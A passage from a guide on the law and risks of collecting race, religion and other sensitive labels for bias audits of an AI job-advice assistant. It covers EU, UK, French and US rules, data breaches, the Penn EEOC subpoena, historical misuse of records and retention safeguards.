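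*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), written about an earlier draft, supported the extension in principle. It comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies reasoned that processing sensitive data creates risks for the people in the test, but a biased system may harm many more people once it is in use.

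The authorities also feared that companies would abuse the permission. The draft required only that the processing be "necessary", and they asked for "strictly necessary", which the final law adopted. They asked for examples of systems that would justify the extension, and the legislators added the one about permits. They also complained that the draft left it unclear whether companies had a duty to look for bias, and the final law says that the extension creates no such duty. Their request to limit the extension to "sufficiently serious" risks was only partly successful, because the final text lists kinds of harm without setting a minimum level of seriousness.

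Civil-society groups have objected more strongly to a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, which the Commission published in November 2025. It would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. *AI* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, called that position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans that creates "massive loopholes for AI". Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) reported on a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

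These objections concern AI companies' use of Europeans' data in general, so they are not evidence that Article 4a is a mistake. The GDPR amendments were still only planned in mid-November 2026, so a builder should follow the existing Article 9. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

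### The United Kingdom and France

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's ban when it left the EU, but the Data Protection Act 2018 makes an exception for monitoring equality. An organisation may process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation if it needs the data to check whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. It must have a written policy covering the data. It may not use the data for decisions about a particular person or in a way likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. It must also stop using a person's data for this purpose if that person objects in writing.

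The British exception suits continuous monitoring better than Article 4a does. It covers keeping equality "under review" and does not require deletion as soon as the bias is corrected, so the makers of a British version of the job-advice assistant could keep checking after each update whether group X gets worse answers. They would still have to delete labels they no longer needed, and they could not use someone's label to change the advice that person receives.

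France is much more restrictive. In 2007 its Constitutional Council struck down a law that would have allowed studies of diversity and discrimination to collect data on ethnic origin. It held that such studies may use objective data but may not be based on race or ethnic origin, because the constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. Researchers can instead ask about facts such as birthplace or previous nationality. Storing data that reveals someone's racial or ethnic origin without consent or another legal basis is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

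French researchers therefore often study discrimination by asking where people's parents were born. This works reasonably well for the children of immigrants, but it misses a Black Parisian whose parents were born in France. Asking about parents' birthplaces may also still fall under Article 9, since a parent's birthplace can reveal a person's ethnic origin through the kind of deduction the CJEU described in 2022.

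Article 4a applies directly in France, but it is unclear how French courts would treat an AI audit that sorted users by ethnicity, because the 2007 decision was about statistical studies. A cautious company would use parents' birthplace in its French audit and protect the answers as special category data. If it compared the results with those from its British audit, it would be comparing differently defined groups.

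## Checking United States law

The makers of the job-advice assistant would find no American equivalent of Article 9. Some US laws forbid organisations to ask about race, some require them to ask, and most regulate only what they do with the answer. For example, a bank that must ask a mortgage applicant's race may break the law by asking the same person when they apply for a car loan.

### Loans where the lender may not ask

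The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the detailed rules in Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars lenders from asking about the race, colour, religion, national origin or sex of an applicant, or of anyone else, in connection with a loan. Loan officers who don't know these traits will find it harder to discriminate by them.

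The main exception is a self-test, in which a lender checks its own compliance with the Act. The lender must tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is asking to monitor its compliance, and that the law forbids it to discriminate against them for their answer or for refusing to answer. If it plans to infer missing answers from applicants' appearance or surnames, it must tell them that too. Since 1996 the law has also let lenders keep the results of a self-test out of most discrimination cases if they correct any likely violation they find.

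Regulation B's ban on asking applicants their race does not mention estimating it from the names and addresses a lender already has. Regulators have used one such method, BISG, where lenders cannot ask. But it would be illegal for a lender to use the estimate in a lending decision. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a manual for bank examiners, explains that a lender generally may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction.

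The rules on age and immigration status are looser. A statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age, as long as it doesn't count an older applicant's age against them. Lenders may also ask about and consider immigration status, although it is a proxy for national origin.

### Mortgages, where the lender must ask

The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask anyone applying for a loan to buy or refinance their main home for their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. The applicant can refuse. But if they refuse in person, the lender must still record their ethnicity, race and sex, as far as possible, from their appearance or surname, and must warn them that it will do this.

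A video call counts as meeting in person. If someone declines by post, by phone or on a website without video, the lender reports only that they did not provide the information. The CFPB's *Appendix B to Part 1003*, which gives the instructions for national mortgage data, also requires the lender to ask again if an online applicant leaves the questions blank without ticking "I do not wish to provide this information" and then meets the lender to complete the application. If the applicant still does not answer, the lender must guess.

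US law requires some lenders to infer a demographic label for an applicant who has declined to give one. To limit the damage from wrong guesses, lenders must report which labels they guessed, so that analysts can exclude them. Lenders may also guess only broad categories, so a loan officer may record an applicant as Asian, but only the applicant can choose "Korean".

Banks with assets of $59 million or less don't have to collect the national mortgage data in 2026, under the CFPB's yearly threshold adjustment. Regulation B's separate requirement to ask applies to lenders of any size.

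### Fewer questions about small businesses

Congress also wanted to know whether small businesses owned by women and minorities could get loans. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* explains that the Dodd-Frank Act, a law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, directs the CFPB to make lenders collect and report data on small-business loan applications. The agency issued its first rule in 2023, but lawsuits and repeated postponements delayed its start.

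A narrower rule took effect on 30 June 2026, and lenders must comply from 1 January 2028. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) compares the two versions:

| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders covered | At least 100 relevant loans a year | At least 1,000 relevant loans a year |
| Businesses covered | Annual revenue up to $5 million | Annual revenue up to $1 million |
| Price of the loan | Collected | Not collected |
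| Reasons for refusal | Collected | Not collected |

A lender must reach the threshold in two consecutive years. The new rule also excludes agricultural loans, merchant cash advances and loans under $1,000. The CFPB argues that starting with fewer lenders and questions will improve data quality and reduce the burden on lenders, and it may expand the rule later.

Covered lenders will still ask about the race, ethnicity and sex of a business's main owners. The data could therefore show that lenders refuse Black owners more often than white owners. But it will not include the lenders' reasons for refusing, or show whether Black owners who got loans paid more for them. Smaller lenders may collect the same data voluntarily if they follow the rule's procedures.

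### The end of the effects test

For almost 50 years, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". Suppose a lender can choose between two credit models that predict defaults equally well and cost the same. The first rejects 40% of applicants from group X, the second rejects 30%, and both reject 20% of everyone else. Under the effects test, using the first model could be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate, because the second would meet the same business need with less harm to group X.

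The effects test therefore gave lenders a reason to run fairness audits, and to estimate applicants' race where they could not ask for it.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ended the test on 21 July 2026. A neutral criterion now violates Regulation B only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. If the first model learned its proxies from old repayment records, and the lender neither knew nor intended this, group X would have no claim under the new wording, and the lender might prefer not to check for proxies.

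Other agencies have made similar changes following President Trump's April 2025 order to end the use of disparate impact as far as possible. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In August 2026, Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

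The government is also removing lenders' reasons to ask about race in order to help a group. Regulation B used to let for-profit lenders offer special loan programmes to people of a particular race or sex who would probably not qualify under ordinary lending standards. Since July 2026, these lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for the programmes. Williams (2026) reported in *New CDFI info collection would eliminate race as criteria* on an October Treasury proposal to stop community development lenders from using race or ethnicity to define the population they serve.

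### Whether the CFPB is right

The legal dispute is about the Act's ban on discriminating "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB reads this as a ban on intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws, but those laws also refer to the results of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit law has no such phrase. The old effects test relied on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB considers this evidence too weak to outweigh the text.

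Critics point out that in 2015 the Supreme Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans, which does not mention results and whose wording resembles the credit law's. The CFPB replies that this part includes an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if disparate-impact claims were impossible, and that the credit law has no such exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but the CFPB also acknowledges that the court said little about why it read the provision this way.

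*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer law group NCLC, argues that regulators and courts could hardly have misread the Act for 50 years as allowing disparate-impact claims. Regulators were consistent, but the court rulings offer weaker support. Two federal appeals courts had accepted such claims with little analysis, and two others had assumed without deciding that they were possible. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law, so borrowers can still ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading.

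The two sides also disagree about what the effects test does in practice. The CFPB argues that fear of a lawsuit makes lenders study their results by race and then change their policies because of race, which the Act was meant to prevent. It also thinks the test raises the cost of developing AI models that could extend credit to more people. Some opponents replied that the agency had given no examples of lenders balancing their results by race. GAO, the federal government's auditor, notes that the CFPB expects the rule to reduce lenders' costs but lacks the data to estimate by how much.

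Opponents consider the effects test especially important for AI because intentional discrimination by an automated model is hard to prove. The CFPB answers that using a proxy as a pretext remains illegal. That would cover a lender that chose postcodes to exclude Black applicants, but it would not help people harmed by a proxy that a model found on its own. The CFPB accepts that some neutral policies with unequal results will escape liability, and says Congress chose this.

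Two lawsuits could reverse the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, D.C. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Their suit challenges the end of the effects test, the limits on special loan programmes and the narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

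Rouzer's announcement, published by one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, cites evidence that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. Researchers can make this comparison because mortgage lenders record race, but they can't make it as directly for car loans or credit cards.

### Why lenders may still run audits

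The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its regulation on these claims, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing them. Mortgage lenders therefore have a legal reason to carry out an audit, as well as the data for one.

For other loans, the reason now comes mainly from the states. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be illegal there. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law.

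In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that its AI model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The model had considered the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, so a lender in Massachusetts takes a legal risk if it doesn't test for it.

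A national lender would probably find it simpler to keep one testing programme than to stop testing in some states. One anonymous commenter on the CFPB's proposal predicted that banks would hardly change their compliance programmes, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue them. But several commenters who supported the rule wanted the CFPB to confirm that lenders could continue to estimate applicants' race for these tests. The CFPB declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that the agency had no authority over the other laws. Lenders can therefore still use BISG to estimate race, but without the CFPB's confirmation.

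### Asking job applicants

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It does not expressly forbid employers to ask about these characteristics, but if an employer asks about an applicant's race and then rejects the applicant, the question can become evidence of discrimination. Employers usually ask on a separate, voluntary form and keep the answers from the people who make hiring decisions.

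The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has long required private employers with at least 100 workers to report their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex. Investigators can also seek such records, as the EEOC's subpoena to the University of Pennsylvania shows.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a federal agency can't remove it by changing a regulation. The EEOC stopped pursuing disparate impact complaints in 2025, but workers can still sue. The 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different pass marks, because of race or sex. This ban probably rules out some technical methods for making AI decisions fairer, since a hiring model's score may well count as a test. An employer may use group labels to discover that a hiring test rejects too many Black applicants, but it may not add points to their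 scores. It could instead remove a question that does not predict how well people do the job.

The rules on disability are stricter. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer generally may not ask about disability before making a job offer, although it may ask whether an applicant can do particular tasks, such as lifting a 20-kilogram box. After a conditional offer, it may ask medical questions if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. A video interview tool could break these rules by inferring a disability from someone's speech, even if the applicant was never asked about it.

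Genetic information is even more restricted. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers from using it to decide whom to hire and, with narrow exceptions, from requesting, requiring or buying it. Family medical history counts as genetic information under the Act, so an AI interviewer should not ask whether an applicant's mother had breast cancer.

### New York City's bias audits

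Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit before they use certain automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates who live in the city. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates

*impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group*

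If the tool selects 120 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio for women is 0.67. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law does not require calculations for age or disability.

The law also sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish its ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. But a rejected woman might use the published figure to support a discrimination claim under another law.

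The city's guidance bars auditors from using inferred labels. If too few applicants have stated their race or sex for a meaningful audit, the auditor may use other test data. Barring inferred labels avoids the errors described earlier, but people who volunteer their race may differ from those who don't, and test data may not resemble the employer's applicants.

Some states also regulate AI in hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. California's 2025 regulations let courts consider whether an employer tested its system for bias and what it did about the results. This gives California employers a reason to keep audit data even if federal agencies never ask for it.

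These employment laws probably don't cover the job-advice assistant as long as it only advises people. If it began matching users with vacancies for employers, it might count as an employment agency, which Title VII also covers.

### State privacy laws

The assistant would still have to check state privacy laws. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but about 20 states have passed broad privacy laws. Most require a company to get a person's consent before processing their sensitive data, which usually includes data revealing race or ethnic origin, religion, health conditions and sexual orientation. California instead lets people limit how a company uses such data.

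Many of these laws apply only to companies above a certain size. Maryland's, for example, generally covers companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 residents, so an assistant with 10,000 users would usually fall outside it. Connecticut broadened its law in July 2026, and it can now cover a company of any size that handles sensitive data. Creating the labels for a fairness audit might therefore bring the makers under Connecticut's law.

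The states also differ on inferences. Colorado's rules explicitly cover a company's guesses about race, religion, health or sexual orientation, and generally require consent for them. A company does not need consent from someone over 13 if the purpose of the inference would be obvious to that person and the company deletes the inference within 24 hours, does not share it, and uses it only for the purpose it has disclosed. A chatbot might meet these conditions if it briefly inferred someone's religion to answer a question about fasting, but not if it saved the guess in its memory.

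California counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to create a profile of someone. In 2022 its attorney general concluded that people who ask for their data are entitled to see these inferences, even if the company generated them itself. It is less clear how courts will treat inferences in states whose laws refer only to data "revealing" race or religion.

Maryland has one of the strictest rules. Since April 2026, a company may collect or process sensitive data only if doing so is strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the person requested. Consent is not enough, and the company may not sell the data at all.

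Maryland's strict-necessity rule could block a fairness audit that would be legal in Europe. Under the EU's Article 4a, the test is whether sensitive data is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, whereas in Maryland it is whether the data is strictly necessary for the service. An assistant can help someone with a CV without knowing their race, even if its makers need that information to find out whether it serves everyone equally well. Maryland's law has an exception for self-testing to prevent discrimination, but the exception is to a separate ban on discriminatory processing, and a company should not assume that it also covers the strict-necessity rule.

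These laws usually exempt financial data that federal privacy law already covers. Outside California, most also exempt information about employees and job applicants. A bank or an employer may therefore have fewer duties under them than a company that makes a chatbot.

### The rules by sector

The table covers race unless it names another category.

| Sector | May ask | Must ask | May infer | May use |
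|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to buy or refinance a main home | Yes | Yes, along with ethnicity, sex, age and marital status | Must do so from appearance or surname if the applicant declines in person or on video | For monitoring, but not to decide who gets a loan |
| Small-business loans | Under the data-collection rule or in a self-test | Larger lenders, from 2028 | No express ban on estimates for testing | For monitoring, but not to decide who gets a loan |
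| Other consumer loans | Generally only in a self-test | No | No express ban on estimates for testing | For testing, but not to decide who gets a loan |
| Employment | Race, with care; disability, generally only after a job offer; genetic information, almost never | Larger employers have long had to report race and sex | Not for New York City's bias audits | For monitoring and testing, but not to adjust test scores |
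| Chatbots and other consumer services | Usually with consent; in Maryland, only if strictly necessary for the service | No | Colorado generally requires consent | For the purpose disclosed to the user, within the limits of state law |

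## Assessing theft, compelled disclosure and reuse of the records

A lender or chatbot company can collect group labels lawfully and still lose control of them. Hackers may steal them, a court may order the company to hand them over, or a new owner or government may find another use for them.

### Why a label is worse to lose than a password

In October 2023 a hacker offered to sell data on customers of 23andMe, which tests people's DNA for ancestry. The company later said the thief had entered about 14,000 accounts by trying passwords that customers had also used on other websites. These accounts displayed the profiles of genetic relatives, so the thief could copy details of about 6.9 million people. The seller advertised separate lists of people with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry, and claimed the Ashkenazi list had a million entries.

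23andMe made its customers choose new passwords, which made the stolen ones useless, but it couldn't do the same for stolen ancestry data because people can't change their ancestry. Even someone who has left a religion can't remove their name from every copy of an old list. Companies often offer credit monitoring after a theft, which may catch a criminal who opens a bank account in someone else's name, but it doesn't stop someone from using the stolen records to find the addresses of Jewish families.

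A wrong label can put someone in the same danger, because an attacker working from a list does not know which entries are wrong. A leak from the job-advice assistant would expose the 450 users wrongly flagged as members of group X to whatever hostility the group faces, and they might never learn why they were targeted.

Some of this information is already public, since neighbours can often see a person's race and many people mention their religion online. But a list lets a stranger find thousands of people at once, including some who have shared the information with only a few friends. Attackers rarely reveal how they found their victims, so it is hard to establish how often such lists lead to violence or harassment.

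### A hacker who wanted admissions data by race

Some thieves want the labels themselves. One person claimed to have broken into three American universities to show that they still favoured Black and Latino applicants, which the Supreme Court had effectively barred in 2023. The universities have confirmed only part of what this person claimed:

| University | What the university confirmed | What others claimed |
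|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Someone probably got into a database in 2021 | The hacker took 7 million Social Security numbers |
| New York University (NYU) | Someone got into its systems in March 2025 and took over its website | The files exposed over a million people |
| Columbia | A hacker stole data on 868,969 people in 2025 | The hacker took 2.5 million applications and 1.8 million Social Security numbers |

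The Minnesota theft became public in 2023, when the hacker boasted about it. If the university is right about when the intrusion happened, the court's ruling can't have prompted it, because the ruling came two years later.

At NYU, the hacker replaced the home page with charts of test scores by race and links to four sets of data on applicants. The hacker claimed to have removed anything that identified students, but Zack Ganot, who helps run DataBreach.com, found that the files still revealed names, addresses, phone numbers and grades, according to The Record's *Hacker defaces NYU website, exposing admissions data on 1 million students*. NYU's student newspaper put the number of applicants at more than 3 million, with records going back to at least 1989. The university regained control of its website in less than three hours, but anyone could have copied the files by then.

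The newspaper also pointed out that the numbers of Black and Latino students at NYU had fallen significantly since the ruling. The hacker therefore exposed all these people to back an accusation that the enrolment figures did not clearly support.

Columbia's data included demographic information along with academic, financial and health insurance records, according to The Record's *Columbia University says hacker stole SSNs and other data of nearly 900,000*. The larger figures in the table come from the hacker, who gave Bloomberg a sample. Reporters checked the sample with eight current and former students and found that it matched their records, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by Claims Journal. This is good evidence that the data was real, but it can't confirm the size of the theft.

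The hacker also gave data to the New York Times, which used it to report that Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, had ticked both "Asian" and "Black or African American" when he applied to Columbia in 2009. Mamdani, who was born in Uganda to a family of Indian descent, said he had been trying to describe a background for which the form had no box. Columbia had rejected him but kept his answers, which became a campaign issue 16 years later.

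Checking people's ages creates records that are just as sensitive. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers had broken into a customer service contractor's systems and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Users had sent many of these images to appeal decisions about their age. The hackers claimed to have far more, which Discord denied. OpenAI's contractor for age checks deletes such images within seven days, so a thief could take only about a week's worth.

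### The demand for names at the University of Pennsylvania

Strong security would not have helped the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), because the organisation that wanted its records had the legal power to demand them. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Penn's president described swastikas on campus buildings and threatening emails to Jewish staff. That December, a member of the EEOC formally accused the university of allowing the harassment of Jewish employees. In July 2025 the agency issued a subpoena for, among other things:

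- the names of employees who had complained of antisemitism
- the private contact details of employees who belonged to Jewish organisations on campus
- the same details for staff in the Jewish Studies Program
- the same details for people who had attended listening sessions on antisemitism or received a survey about it.

The agency wanted to reach victims and witnesses directly. It considered asking for the details of all employees but decided it did not have enough staff to call 20,000 people. It could not ask for a list of Jewish employees, because federal law requires employers to keep data on race and sex but not on religion. According to the judge's opinion in FindLaw's *U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Trustees of the University of Pennsylvania*, the agency therefore looked for employees connected with the Jewish community at Penn.

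The demand used memberships and jobs as proxies for religion. A list made this way would include non-Jewish scholars of Jewish history and leave out Jewish employees who had joined no Jewish organizations. The lack of a religion field made the list less accurate but did not prevent the demand.

Penn gave the EEOC about 900 pages of documents but would not identify people without their consent. It cited the history of governments compiling lists of Jews, and argued that employees would be less willing to confide in the university if it handed over their names. Penn offered to tell all employees about the investigation so that anyone who wished could contact the agency. The EEOC called this unworkable. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Federal commission says Penn employed ‘intensive and relentless public relations campaign’* (2026), the agency said messages passed on by an employer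 could frighten or confuse people and make retaliation more likely.

Both arguments have some merit. Employees who fear their employer may well prefer to hear directly from an investigator, and the agency has to find people before it can protect them. But Penn's offer would have let each employee decide whether to come forward, and more than 150 Jewish faculty members asked the court not to enforce the subpoena.

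On 31 March 2026 Judge Gerald Pappert ordered Penn to comply, but did not require it to reveal which organisation anyone belonged to. He held that phone numbers, addresses and attendance at a campus event were not intimate enough for constitutional privacy protection, and noted that the Jewish Studies Program already listed its staff online. He found no evidence that the EEOC would publish the names or that employees would face a serious risk of violence if it did. An EEOC employee who leaks such information can face a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in prison.

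Penn and the groups that joined the case warned that hackers might steal the list from the EEOC, or that other parts of the government might obtain it. They cited a March 2025 presidential order to give designated officials wider access to agencies' records. Pappert replied that any information a government stores could be breached, and that nothing required the EEOC to share what it collected. His reasoning is sound for a legal challenge that needed evidence of likely harm. A company deciding whether to create a record can give more weight to an unlikely but severe harm, because it has no duty to create the record.

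The agency also called Penn's security worries "disingenuous", since hackers had stolen data from Penn itself in October 2025. Have I Been Pwned's *University of Pennsylvania Data Breach* reports that the files that appeared online the following February, mostly from a donor database, contained 624,000 email addresses and, in a small subset of records, the person's religion. The hackers had claimed to hold records on 1.2 million people, a figure Penn said overstated the impact. SecureWorld's *Hacker Claims 1.2 Million Records in University of Pennsylvania Breach* reports that their screenshots also appeared to show race and sexual orientation, but Have I Been Pwned does not list either among the published data.

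On 27 April Pappert suspended his order while Penn appealed. He thought the appeal was unlikely to succeed but narrowly accepted that handing over the information could cause irreparable harm, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Court pauses enforcement of subpoena seeking list of Jewish students, faculty* (2026) reported. Winning the appeal would have done Penn little good if the agency already had the names.

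The EEOC then withdrew the subpoena on 23 July but continued its wider investigation. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *How Penn’s legal battle with the EEOC unfolded* (2026), the agency agreed not to seek the information again during its current investigation, and Penn dropped its appeal and agreed not to ask the court to cancel the March ruling. Penn Today, the university's news service, published a statement that Penn had disclosed none of the contact information the subpoena sought.

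The faculty and student groups had not accepted the deal and continued their own appeal. Whitford (2026) reported in *AAUP Nets Legal Victory Against EEOC in Penn Case* that the appeals court cancelled the ruling on 6 October. The EEOC can therefore no longer cite it to persuade another university to give in. But the groups had argued mainly that the ruling should not stand after the withdrawal deprived them of the chance to contest it, so their success does not establish that such a demand is illegal.

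### Wartime uses of census and population records

Penn's lawyers were alluding to the Second World War, when governments used peacetime records against the people in them. In the United States, the Census Bureau told the army how many Japanese Americans lived in areas as small as a city block. The army used these counts in 1942 when it forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes on the West Coast into camps. Congress also suspended census confidentiality that year.

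The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer later found documents showing that in 1943 the bureau had also given the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. They did not find proof that the bureau supplied names for the removals on the West Coast. But the block counts were useful to the army even without names, so totals can also be harmful. The makers of the job-advice assistant can safely keep a total such as "40 of 100", but should not break it down by street.

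Dutch population registers recorded each resident's religion for ordinary administrative purposes. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers took control of the registers. In 1941 they ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. The Nazis murdered roughly three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

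The registers helped the occupiers find people, but historians cannot say how many more would have survived without them. The three countries also differed in their occupation authorities, the conduct of their local police and the chances of escape. The historian Marnix Croes found that survival rates varied widely between Dutch municipalities even though they used the same registration system, so the registers alone can't explain the death toll.

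Destroying the records in time also proved difficult. In March 1943, eight months after the deportations began, resistance members set off explosives in Amsterdam's registry, but they destroyed only about 15% of its records. The Germans executed twelve of those involved.

These cases show that the people who create a record may have no say in how it is used later, and that a legal promise holds only while the law behind it stays in force. A company can't use them to estimate how likely such a reversal is today.

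Commercial reuse is much more likely. When 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among its most valuable assets. The drug company Regeneron bid for the business before a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder bought it. Both bidders promised to respect the existing privacy policy, but customers had not chosen either of them when they submitted their samples.

### What cheap dossiers mean for leaked records

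A stolen list is more dangerous if the thief can easily find out more about the people on it. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an AI agent that compiles a dossier on a person from online sources anyone can query. They asked it intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and locations. The agent matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers rated the dossiers about themselves as highly accurate and estimated that each represented a median of 30 hours of human work. The agent occasionally found home addresses, hidden relatives and evidence of affairs.

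*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) estimated that profiling one person with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, cost less than $3. At $3 each, dossiers on the 1,350 users flagged as members of group X would cost about $4,000. One investigator spending 30 hours on each dossier would need about 20 years to do the same work. Before AI agents, few people would have spent that much time profiling ordinary users of a job-advice service.

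A leaked list of labels still helps an attacker find a small group, even if stored labels arguably matter less now that the attacker might infer them from public information. Using inference alone, the attacker would have to investigate a whole population and would wrongly flag many people outside the group. Starting from the list removes most of that work.

Removing names from the records gives some protection, but less than it used to. CyberScoop reported on an earlier study, also involving Paleka, in which a language model correctly identified 9 of 125 people from profiles supplied by the AI company Anthropic, often using only a summary of the profile. The other 116 stayed anonymous in that test, but the owner of a leaked file can't withdraw it, and better models could later identify more of the people in it.

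### Who might want the records, and for how long

Before storing group labels, a builder should list who might want them and what those people could do. For the job-advice assistant, the list might begin like this:

| Who might want the labels | What they could do with them |
|---|---|
| A criminal | Threaten to reveal who belongs to group X unless the company or its users pay |
| A political activist | Publish the list, or use it to accuse the company of favouritism |
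| A government agency | Investigate discrimination, or find members of the group for another purpose |
| A company that buys the assistant | Use the labels in advertising |
| A curious employee | Look up a neighbour or former partner |

The list should cover both members of the group and people who would be harmed by a wrong label. It also has to allow for change, because a group that faces little hostility today may face much more under another government.

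The next step is to decide how long to keep the labels. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing them in any given year, and that this chance stays the same. The chance of at least one theft in *t* years is

*1 − 0.98ᵗ*

For ten years of storage, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. For 90 days, *t* is 90 ÷ 365, and the chance is about 0.5%.

The number of labels matters too. Suppose the chance of theft is 2% a year and a thief would take every label. Keeping labels on all 10,000 users for ten years would then expose about 1,800 people on average, while keeping them on a sample of 1,000 users for 90 days would expose about five. The 2% is invented, and few companies could estimate their own figure with any confidence, but keeping fewer labels for less time reduces the risk whatever the true figure is.

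This calculation assumes that the company collects the labels once. If it keeps labelling new users and deletes each label after 90 days, it will always hold labels that could be stolen, and the chance of a theft over ten years is still 18%. But each theft would expose only the most recent 90 days of labels instead of up to ten years' worth.

The calculation also leaves out court orders and changes of ownership or government. These are even harder to predict, but the longer a company keeps a record, the more time there is for one of them to happen.

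### Safeguards that stop thieves but not courts

Most security measures protect records from people who have no right to see them, and a court can give someone that right.

| Safeguard | Against a thief | Against a court order |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the labels, with the company holding the key | Helps unless the thief also gets the key | Does not help, because the company can decrypt them |
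| Storing names and labels separately | Helps if the thief finds only one of the files | Does not help, because the court can demand both |
| Limiting and logging staff access | Helps | Does not help |
| Encrypting the labels, with only the user holding the key | Helps | Helps, because the company can't read them |
| Deleting the labels | Helps if the thief comes later | Helps if the demand comes later |

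If only users hold the key, the company normally cannot use the labels in an audit. Some methods let a company compare groups without holding readable labels, though they take more work to set up.

A company can also fight a demand in court, as Penn did. Penn's challenge kept the information from the EEOC for a year, and the agency dropped its demand for details of who belonged to which organisation before withdrawing the subpoena. But Penn is a wealthy university with support from its faculty and national organisations. A start-up with 10,000 users would probably hand over the file.

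Deleting the records is the most reliable safeguard against theft and compelled disclosure, and European law may require it anyway. But once an American company receives a subpoena or expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve the relevant records, and destroying them can be a crime. Deletion should therefore run automatically on a schedule that the company sets before it collects anything. The schedule also has to cover backups and contractors' copies, since the identity documents in the Discord theft came from a contractor's systems.

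## Asking people directly and letting them decline

The makers of the job-advice assistant need at least a few group labels to find out how well it serves group X. The simplest way to get them is to ask users, who must be free to refuse. The makers should work in this order:

1. Confirm that the law allows the question.
2. State what the answers are for.
3. Choose when to ask.
4. Write the categories.
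5. Offer "prefer not to say".
6. Keep the answers away from the system that gives the advice.
7. Let people change or delete their answers.

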